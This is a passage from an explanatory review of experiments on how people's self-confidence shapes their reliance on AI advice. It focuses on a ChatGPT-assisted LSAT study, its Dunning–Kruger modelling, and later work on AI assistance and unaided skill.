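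Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but those who were less confident in their own decisions did not. Students also used the aid that was less accurate than they were, even with feedback after each decision. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students saw the job as teamwork and felt that the aid should contribute. If so, people can follow a worse adviser without doubting themselves.

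Using the weaker aid could still have been sensible. When a bar is so close to the borderline that an inspector can only guess, a cue that is right 70% of the time is better than the guess. The study also measured confidence coarsely, with a single five-point rating for a whole block of decisions, and each combination of aid and feedback had only 20 students.

The relation is clearer in studies that measure confidence in each answer. When Takayanagi and colleagues asked people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall, unsure participants followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The table shows how often people switched when they and the AI disagreed.

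| Confidence in first prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Below the median | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Participants chose between only two predictions, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI had been right. In these cases, unsure participants switched to the AI's wrong answer 43% of the time, twice as often as confident participants. Unsure participants accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice, so their doubt did not help them tell the two apart.

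Their doubt may still have been reasonable. They had to predict a share price over three days from a summary of about 50 words, and the researchers had chosen roughly equal numbers of companies whose shares rose and fell. If the participants did little better than chance, their low confidence was accurate.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* comes closer to separating doubt from error. It reports the relation mentioned earlier, between low confidence and adopting the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the person's first answer was right. This makes it less likely that the relation exists only because people gave up wrong answers. But lucky guesses and well-founded answers both count as right, so the analysis can't fully separate justified doubt from mistaken doubt.

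Some doubt is justified. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports an experiment in which people switched to contrary advice more often when their own answer was wrong. But doubt can also be harmful. When Ma and colleagues studied income predictions, people made more errors after doubting answers that were right.

### How an AI's confidence changes people's own

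Seeing an AI's confidence can also change people's confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues asked 270 people to predict incomes in three rounds of 40 profiles. People worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they gave an answer and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 profiles and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated.

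The researchers also randomly varied feedback and the AI's role. Half of the participants learned after each profile whether they had been right. The AI advised the person, shared the decision on equal terms (the more confident of the two decided), or made the decision while the person watched.

In each round, Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The average gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations when people worked with the AI, and in the third round it was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Accuracy didn't change, so changes in skill don't explain the shift in confidence. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so even people who only watched it decide moved towards its level of confidence.

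Feedback on their answers weakened the effect.

| Feedback after each profile | Shift towards the AI's confidence while working with it | Shift remaining when working alone again |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.53 standard deviations | 0.41 standard deviations |
| Yes | 0.32 standard deviations | 0.18 standard deviations (could be due to chance) |

Li and colleagues suggest that feedback gives people evidence of their own accuracy, so their confidence moves towards that accuracy instead of towards the AI's confidence. Feedback had a different effect in the chess experiment because it concerned the final move, which the AI had influenced. To judge their own accuracy, people need feedback on the answer they gave before seeing any advice.

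A weakness of the experiment is that everybody saw an AI with the same average confidence. The evidence for a movement towards 80% is therefore only a before-and-after comparison, and people might have settled near that level simply with practice. Li and colleagues point out that confident people became less confident while unsure people became more confident. Regression to the mean would cause that too, although it would not normally bring the group as a whole closer to the AI's confidence. The blood-cell experiment described earlier provides the missing comparison, because its groups saw the same AI express different levels of confidence.

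In the income experiment, most people were moving away from self-doubt. They got about 64% right alone, and in the second round 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Moving towards the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence would have improved their calibration. The other 44 were underconfident and less confident than the AI, so they could also benefit from moving towards it, until their confidence matched their accuracy.

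Nobody was both underconfident and more confident than the AI. A cautious AI would create or worsen self-doubt specifically in such people and in well-calibrated people whose accuracy exceeds the AI's stated confidence. For example, someone might get 85 of 100 questions right and be 85% confident on average. After they work with an AI that consistently reports 65% confidence, their own confidence falls to 75%. The next AI reports 80% confidence but gets only 70 questions right. If they follow whichever side is more confident, they will now accept this AI's answers and get 70 right, whereas before they would have kept their own and got 85 right.

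People's confidence in the income experiment also became less closely related to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.17 in the first round, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign of worse calibration, but the correlation was weak to begin with, and a drop of this size could be due to chance.

Among the 90 people whom the AI advised, those with higher calibration error accepted both good and bad advice less often. Li and colleagues explain that most of them were overconfident, so those with worse calibration had more confidence in their own answers. This fits the idea that confidence makes people keep their answers, but it provides little evidence about people who underrate themselves.

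These 90 people switched to the AI's answer in roughly 60% of disagreements. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would have been right in about 69% of those cases. Much of their deference was therefore sensible.

### Who asks for advice, and what it does to them

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch let people choose whether to see the AI's advice, which most experiments show to everyone. In their first study, 200 Americans each planned four events: a staff retreat, an office open day, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then press a button to see a plan written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step.

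People asked for the plan 81% of the time. The odds of asking were about five times as high for each standard deviation of extra confidence in the AI, and about a fifth as high for each standard deviation of extra confidence in themselves. Both kinds of confidence mattered, unlike in the chess experiment. Colombatto and colleagues think the task may explain the difference, because a written plan gives people much more to judge the AI by than a bare chess move does.

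Among people who asked for the AI's advice, those who doubted themselves also copied more of it. More than half of the plans by people who asked were nearly copies of the AI's text. Only 15% of their plans included the step missing from the advice, compared with 30% of the plans by people who declined it. This differs from over-reliance as defined earlier, because the advice was incomplete rather than wrong, and nobody had given up a better plan of their own.

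Asking also had large benefits. By ChatGPT's scoring, plans by people who asked contained 55% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 27% for people who declined. The study therefore doesn't show that less confident people were wrong to ask.

#### Why calibration fell in only one of the studies

Colombatto and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that more confident people write more complete plans. Among people who asked for advice, more confident people wrote less complete plans. The share of model steps in their plans was two percentage points lower for each standard deviation of self-confidence. Among people who declined advice, the relation was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.046).

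In the second study, a random half of 300 people received the AI's plan for two of the four events, and the others planned all four alone. More confident people now wrote slightly more complete plans, and receiving advice did not detectably change this. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the earlier result came from people's decisions to rely on the AI rather than from seeing its advice.

Copying could produce this pattern even if everyone accurately judged how good they were at planning. The AI's plan was more complete than most people's, so a doubter who copied it handed in a better plan than a confident person who asked for it but wrote their own. Less confident people would then tend to hand in better plans. In the second study, only a quarter of the plans written with advice were close copies, so copying could have had less effect there.

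#### Advice and later self-confidence

In the first study, people who declined advice became more confident in themselves after writing their plan, and people who asked for it became more confident in the AI. People who turn down help may learn that they can manage without it, or may want to justify their choice.

The second study can separate the effect of advice from the effect of choosing it. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but average self-confidence afterwards was the same with and without advice. With advice, people's later ratings of self-confidence depended less on their earlier ones. Those who started out unsure of themselves ended up slightly more confident than similar people without advice, and those who started out sure ended up slightly less confident.

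None of this carried over to the last event, which everybody planned alone, so AI advice doesn't always have a lasting effect on people's self-confidence. The effect may have lasted longer in the income experiment because people saw a numerical confidence rating 40 times and then did the same task again, whereas here they saw two plans and then planned a different kind of event.

Self-confidence may also affect how carefully people check what an AI gives them. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Those who were more confident in their ability to do a task reported putting more effort into thinking critically about the AI's work. If less confident workers do check less, they will miss more mistakes. But the workers reported their own effort, and skilled workers may both feel more confident and find checking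 easier. In their first study, Colombatto and colleagues found no link between self-confidence and including the missing step. In the second, where they removed three steps, more confident people included more of them, with or without advice.

### Accepting wrong advice without self-doubt

People can also accept wrong advice while feeling sure of themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. People with the AI said "I don't know" less often and reported higher confidence. When they had no incentive to be accurate, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right. So some of them must have given a wrong answer when they knew the right one or could have worked it out.

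The paper suggests that a fluent answer makes people decide too early that they know enough. This differs from the hypothesis that people defer because they underrate themselves, although both lead to over-reliance. A person who started with little confidence could also become sure of the AI's wrong answer, so confidence measured after the advice can be misleading.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* shows why it matters when confidence is measured. Students who could use ChatGPT freely ended up 7.7 points more confident in their decisions than students working alone, and those who accepted more wrong advice tended to be more confident at the end (a correlation of 0.29). The students may have become confident because they had accepted an answer that sounded right, so these final ratings alone don't establish that overconfidence causes over-reliance.

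Overrating the AI is another possible cause. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) asked 240 people to rate their own ability and the AI's before they predicted incomes, and again for each profile. People tended to rate the AI more highly on particular profiles than they had in general, but information about the AI's performance removed this optimism. People's general opinions of themselves, however, still influenced how they rated their ability on single profiles, even when they had information about the task or the AI. A low opinion of oneself might therefore be hard to correct, but it affected what people delegated more than how well they did.

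Even people who judge themselves accurately may have good reason to follow wrong advice. In the quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, teams gave up more than 10% of their right answers when both of their AIs gave the same wrong answer. Agreement between two AIs is usually a sign that their answer is right, so these teams did not necessarily underrate their own knowledge.

### Few tests that change self-confidence directly

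The claim that self-doubt causes over-reliance is less well tested than the claim that overconfidence causes under-reliance. Few experiments come close to changing only participants' self-confidence and then offering them advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes a study by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues. They showed 14 people displays of dots and altered the displays in ways that changed how confident people felt but not how accurate they were. Participants believed they had a partner, either another person or a machine trained to do as well as a person. Their confidence predicted whether they switched answers, and they were less confident when they thought the partner was a machine.

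This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation, because confidence varied for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If people switched more on the displays that made them less confident, their doubt was the likely cause. But 14 people is a very small sample, and judging dots requires little of the knowledge people use when they doubt a diagnosis or a legal argument.

Takayanagi and colleagues also changed people's confidence without changing the facts. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each company summary and randomly chose which one a participant saw. People were more confident in their predictions after reading an emotional version than after a neutral one. The researchers did not report whether the wording also changed how often people accepted the AI's advice. If it did, that would be evidence that confidence affects acceptance, although a positive summary might also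 make a predicted rise seem more plausible.

The more obvious method is to tell people that they did badly. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, did this without lying. Their 900 participants saw sequences of eight successes or failures and judged whether to count on a success next. Most of the sequences had actually been followed by a success on some occasions and a failure on others, so the researchers could choose outcomes that made the most common judgments right for some participants and wrong for others.

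Participants then chose whether to see predictions from an AI or a human forecaster in a final round. Good or bad feedback did not detectably change their relative preference for the AI. But they could choose only between these two outside sources, not their own judgment. Someone who has lost confidence in their own judgment might want more help without caring whether it comes from a person or a machine.

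In three experiments, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022, *Adapting to the algorithm*) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and used training and summary feedback to help them assess their own skill. Participants then used the algorithm selectively instead of always following or ignoring it. This suggests that people can make sensible use of a direct comparison between their own accuracy and an algorithm's, but it doesn't show what happens when they underrate themselves, because participants learned about both together.

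## Law-school test questions with ChatGPT: when nearly everyone overrates the result

In most of the experiments so far, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. With a chatbot, they can paste in a question before thinking about it, and the answer they hand in is partly the AI's work. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked people how well they had done on a logic test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they overestimated their scores by almost four questions out of 20. The detailed figures below come from this paper, a draft of the article that *Computers in Human Behavior* later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, gives the same results in rounded form for the published article.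 People gained about three points with ChatGPT, and on average they estimated their score at 17 when it was 13.

### Twenty questions and a chat window

The 20 questions came from the American law-school admission test, and Jansen and colleagues had used them in their large study of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Participants saw each question beside a chat with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. They had to send at least one prompt per question and could copy the question with a button. After each answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many questions they had got right.

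In Study 1, all 246 participants used ChatGPT, and Fernandes and colleagues compared them with the 3,543 people whom Jansen and colleagues had tested without AI. Study 2 had its own comparison group, and its participants could earn a bonus by estimating their score accurately.

| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
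| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimation | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Jansen's participants had averaged 9.45, so the gain in Study 1 was 3.5 points. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts at the test, slightly more than the people who used it.

The last column matters most for the claim that AI distorts self-assessment, because it shows that people who worked alone overestimated their score as much as people with ChatGPT did. In Study 2, ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. That comparison is flawed because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work alone but only five of the 250 recruited to use ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. It is still better than the comparison in Study 1, where the two groups came from different research projects.

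ChatGPT didn't change discrimination either. Fernandes and colleagues measured it as the chance that a person's right answer had a higher confidence rating than one of their wrong answers, where 0.5 means no discrimination. The average was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. Average confidence was 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones with ChatGPT, and 78 and 73 without it. The draft attributes overestimation with AI partly to weak discrimination, but discrimination was about as weak when people worked alone.

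People with and without ChatGPT both underestimated their number of mistakes by about four, but this was a larger share of the total for people with ChatGPT because they made fewer mistakes. They expected about 2.9 mistakes and made 6.7, so they failed to allow for more than half of them. People without ChatGPT expected 6.4 and made 10.3.

### Overrating ChatGPT as well as oneself

To estimate a joint score, people have to judge both their own contribution and ChatGPT's. After the test, participants in Study 1 also estimated how many questions ChatGPT would have got right alone and how many they would have got right without it.

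| | Average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.65 |
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Person without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.45 (Jansen's participants) |

The first estimate is a little rough, because its spread is so large that some people must have entered impossible numbers above 20. But the two score groups with no sign of such entries averaged 17.7 and 18.0. Participants therefore overrated ChatGPT by about four questions, which is enough to explain the whole error in their joint estimate. A person who copied every answer and believed that ChatGPT gets 17.7 right would expect to score 17.7, even with no opinion of their own ability. Participants also guessed correctly that they had done slightly worse than ChatGPT would have alone.

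People who overestimate their score with ChatGPT's help may rely on it too little or too much. Suppose two people both expect to score 17 with its help. One thinks she would also get 17 alone, while the other thinks he would get 10 alone but trusts ChatGPT to get him to 17. She will tend to reject the AI's answers, and he will tend to accept them unchecked. The hypothesis about overrating one's own accuracy applies only to her.

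The difference may help explain why this experiment looks so unlike the one by He and colleagues, in which overestimators turned down most of the good advice. People in that experiment also estimated their score with AI, and the AI was about as accurate as ChatGPT was here. But that AI was unfamiliar, and people may have underrated it, as they did in the experiment with hotel reviews. People who overestimate their score with AI can rely on it too little or too much, depending on whether they overrate themselves or the AI.

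### What "disappeared" means in the model

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared when people used AI. They base this on a statistical model with two parameters, which they call bias and noise. Let *θ* be a person's skill, and let Φ be the curve that converts it into a probability, so that a skill of 0 gives a 50% chance of a right answer and a skill of 1 gives 84%. Then

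share of questions the person gets right = Φ(*θ*)

share the person believes they got right = Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*).

People judge themselves correctly on average when the bias *b* is 0 and the noise *σ* is 1. A positive *b* raises everyone's estimate. A *σ* above 1 pulls estimates towards 50% correct, so they vary less between people than the scores do. Fernandes and colleagues say the Dunning–Kruger pattern requires both a positive *b* and a *σ* above 1.

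| Group | Bias | Noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Jansen's participants, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 (1.69 to 1.88) |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 (0.93 to 1.36) |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 (1.18 to 1.96) |

In both studies, the noise with ChatGPT was statistically indistinguishable from 1, and this is what they mean by the pattern's disappearance. It doesn't mean that low and high scorers overestimated equally. Putting the Study 2 values into the formula gives these estimates:

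| Actual score | Estimate with ChatGPT (error) | Estimate without AI (error) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.7 (+4.7) | 11.9 (+4.9) |
| 10 | 14.2 (+4.2) | 13.8 (+3.8) |
| 13 | 16.3 (+3.3) | 15.4 (+2.4) |
| 16 | 18.1 (+2.1) | 17.0 (+1.0) |

The statistical model predicts that, even among people using ChatGPT, those who score 7 overestimate their score by more than twice as much as those who score 16. One reason is that nobody can expect a score above 20, so high scorers have less room to overestimate.

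In the raw results of both studies, the lowest-scoring group with ChatGPT overestimated significantly more than the highest-scoring group. The test statistics imply that the lowest group's error was roughly three times the highest group's with ChatGPT and about five times without AI, so the pattern was weaker with ChatGPT. These results don't support Dolan's statement that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts.

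The model also provides little evidence about the Dunning–Kruger account. It uses a single value of *σ* for everyone in a group, so insight cannot depend on skill as it did in one of the models by Jansen and colleagues. A shared bias and a shared pull towards the middle produce the whole pattern, much as critics of the account say they do. If the pattern fades with AI, that is not evidence that low scorers have lost a special deficit, because the model doesn't include one.

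### Scores that are too close together

ChatGPT gave nearly everyone access to the same answers, so scores bunched together. The standard deviation of scores in Study 2 was 2.4 points with ChatGPT and 3.6 without it. This alone flattens a graph of score groups, because the lowest group is closer to the highest. The "quarters" also become unequal in size when many people have the same score. In Study 1, the "bottom quarter" had 110 members and the "top quarter" had 22.

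The model partly avoids this problem by using each person's score instead of groups. A narrow range of scores makes the noise harder to estimate but doesn't by itself move the estimate towards 1. Study 2 adds a comparison group recruited at the same time and offered the same bonus, but that group can't undo the narrowing, which ChatGPT causes.

In Study 2, ChatGPT narrowed the spread of scores and was also associated with a steeper rise in estimates as scores rose. The two effects can be separated using the published correlations and standard deviations. For each extra question a person got right, the average estimate rose by 0.29 points without AI and 0.44 with ChatGPT, so overestimation fell by 0.71 and 0.56 points respectively. Between a person one standard deviation below the average score and a person one standard deviation above it, overestimation fell by 5.1 points without AI and 2.7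 with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had only narrowed the spread of scores, without changing the slope, the fall would have been 3.5 points. The narrower spread therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction from 5.1 to 2.7. The rest comes from the difference in slopes, which is small enough to be chance.

Luck also contributes to the differences in scores. If everyone using ChatGPT had a 67% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with the actual 2.4. This calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because some questions were surely easier for ChatGPT than others. But the high and low scorers with ChatGPT probably differed much less in ability than those without it, so comparing them is a poor test of how skill affects self-assessment.

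Kruger and Dunning's best-known graphs used ranks, and the pattern did not weaken at all when measured that way. The lowest-scoring group in Study 1 placed itself at the 65th percentile on average. Given the sizes of the groups, its true average must have been around the 22nd, so it overestimated its rank by more than 40 points. The highest-scoring group placed itself at the 71st percentile, but its true average must have been around the 95th, an underestimate of more than 20 points. These errors are unsurprising, since participants could hardly know how well strangers had done with the same chatbot.

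### Reliance errors that nobody measured

The experiment could not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants recorded no answer before consulting ChatGPT, so the data cannot show when they gave up a right answer of their own or kept a wrong one. In their draft, Fernandes and colleagues describe the participants as relying too much on AI, but they inferred this from the prompts and from participants' written accounts of how they had used the chatbot.

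In those descriptions, 59% of Study 1 participants said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Another 22% used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13% described it as a partner. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institution, Aalto University, reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

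That is hard to reconcile with the draft's count of 11,944 prompts for 4,920 answers, or 2.4 per answer. A few people who sent many prompts could have raised the average, but most of the prompts were copies of the questions, and only 3,074 remained after the researchers filtered these out. The removed prompts come to 1.8 per answer, so either people pasted many questions in more than once or some prompts were logged twice. People in Study 2 also took longer with ChatGPT, about 52 minutes compared with 25 without it.

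Participants who accepted every ChatGPT answer would average 13.65 points, the same as ChatGPT. The actual participants averaged 0.7 points less in Study 1 and 0.3 less in Study 2. Dolan suggests that they sometimes accepted incorrect advice and sometimes overrode correct advice. Only the second could help explain the shortfall, because ChatGPT's own score already includes its mistakes. On balance, people must have lost points by overriding right answers, by prompting in ways that produced worse answers, or through slips. More than half of the participants beat ChatGPT's average, but roughly half of any group that copied every answer would too, because ChatGPT's score varies from one attempt to the next.

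For most participants, following ChatGPT was also the right choice. The average person got fewer than ten questions right alone, and copying ChatGPT's answers would have added about four correct answers. Overrating the joint result causes harm later, when somebody has to decide whether the work is good enough to use. An assistant might ask a colleague to check 20 answers only if she expects more than five to be wrong. If she expects three mistakes when there are really seven, she won't ask.

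### People who say they know AI

Fernandes and colleagues also gave the ChatGPT users a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who claimed more technical understanding scored no better on the test but overestimated their score more (correlations of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2). In Study 2 they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (−0.21).

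The correlation of 0.21 is too weak to justify Aalto University's description of this as a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect. People one standard deviation higher in claimed understanding overestimated their scores by about 0.8 questions more on average. Critical appraisal and practical use had weaker links with overestimation, and most of those links could be due to chance.

The questionnaire records what people say they know about AI, so someone who rates themselves generously may do so for both their knowledge and their score. This may also have happened with the self-declared experts in the restaurant game. Horowitz and Kahn, who included quiz questions in their measure, found that people with a stronger background in AI were better at choosing which of its recommendations to follow. The two results are compatible if claiming to understand AI differs from understanding it, but neither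 study tested that directly.

### Mistaking help for one's own ability

Overrating a joint result is different from believing one could have done the work alone. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) studied the second error in eight experiments with 2,440 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants received outside help with tasks involving general knowledge, memory for past events and problem solving. They judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it.

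A likely reason is that both conditions give people a chance to notice that they are stuck. If the answer appears at once, they never find out whether they would have thought of it. The ChatGPT experiment met neither condition, since participants had to use prompts and nothing made them wait. Yet they did not seem to take credit for the AI's work. They thought they would have got 11.6 questions right alone, while the people in Study 2 who worked alone thought they had got 13.6. This comparison is imperfect, because the figures come from different studies and asking people to imagine working without ChatGPT reminds them that it helped, but it does not suggest that ChatGPT inflated people's opinion of their unaided ability.

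Research on internet searches has also produced mixed results. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review, cites several studies in which looking things up gave people the illusion that they had already known them, and one that failed to replicate the effect. It adds that the illusion may do little harm if doctors will have the same sources at work. Likewise, people need to know how accurate they are with ChatGPT if they will always have it, and how accurate they are alone if they may lose access.

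The ChatGPT results are also the central evidence for Koch's theory of metacognitive decoupling. According to the theory, AI improves people's output far more than their understanding, but people judge their ability by the output. They therefore rate themselves more highly, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch presents no new data. The evidence Koch uses for the gap between output and understanding comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Students who practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later test without it. A tutor designed to protect learning largely avoided the loss.

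Study 2 fits part of the theory, since estimates rose as much as scores did, leaving overestimation unchanged. But Fernandes and colleagues did not test participants without ChatGPT afterwards, so they have no measure of understanding. The theory is also hard to refute on calibration, because either a decline or no change would support it.

Later experiments support the claim that AI can improve people's output without improving their understanding. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 on the first 12. On the last three, which everyone did alone, that group did worse and gave up more readily. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a board game in which players try to hold the most of 64 discs. Players with AI finished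 with 27.3 discs on average and players without it with 21.5, but once the AI was removed the difference shrank to 0.25, which could be due to chance. The evidence in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is weaker. People with cheap access to AI improved less at logic puzzles than people with none, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The part of the theory about self-assessment has less support. In the board game, players' ratings of their success correlated 0.41 with their results when they had AI and 0.43 when they did not, so AI did not weaken the correlation. In the fractions study by Maier and colleagues, 704 people predicted their scores on a final six-question test, which they took without AI. The group that had practised without AI underestimated its score by 0.9 questions, and the four groups that had practised with AI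 underestimated theirs by 0.5 to 0.7. The groups did not differ significantly in this error or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also underrated themselves, predicting about 37% correct when the average was 51%. Those who had not been given AI thought it would raise their score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect of 3.9. Those who had been given it estimated the gain at 3.0 points. In that study, students with experience of AI estimated its effect more accurately, so the large overestimates on the law-school questions may not be typical of AI use in general.

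### A better model could turn overestimation into underestimation

These follow-ups use different tasks, so they don't show what would happen if people answered the same 20 questions with a newer model. GPT-4o got 68% of those 20 questions right. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested models from 2025 on other LSAT questions. On 633 logical-reasoning questions, GPT-5 got 99.1% right, Claude Opus 4 got 98.0% and DeepSeek-R1 got 97.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 questions right on a complete test.

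A person who copied every answer from a model that gets 99% right would score about 19.8 out of 20. If they still expected 17, as people did with GPT-4o, they would underestimate their score by almost three questions. Expectations may rise as models improve, but people could overestimate a score of 19.8 by at most 0.2. The main way to lose points would be to overrule the AI, so the danger would again be that people who overrate their own logic rely on it too little.

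Not every model is that good, and people may not be able to tell from the reasoning it writes out. Ku also tested two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They write out their reasoning in the same format as DeepSeek-R1, but they got only 54% and 57% of the 633 questions right. Someone who copied the weaker model's answers and expected to get 17 out of 20 right would get about 11.
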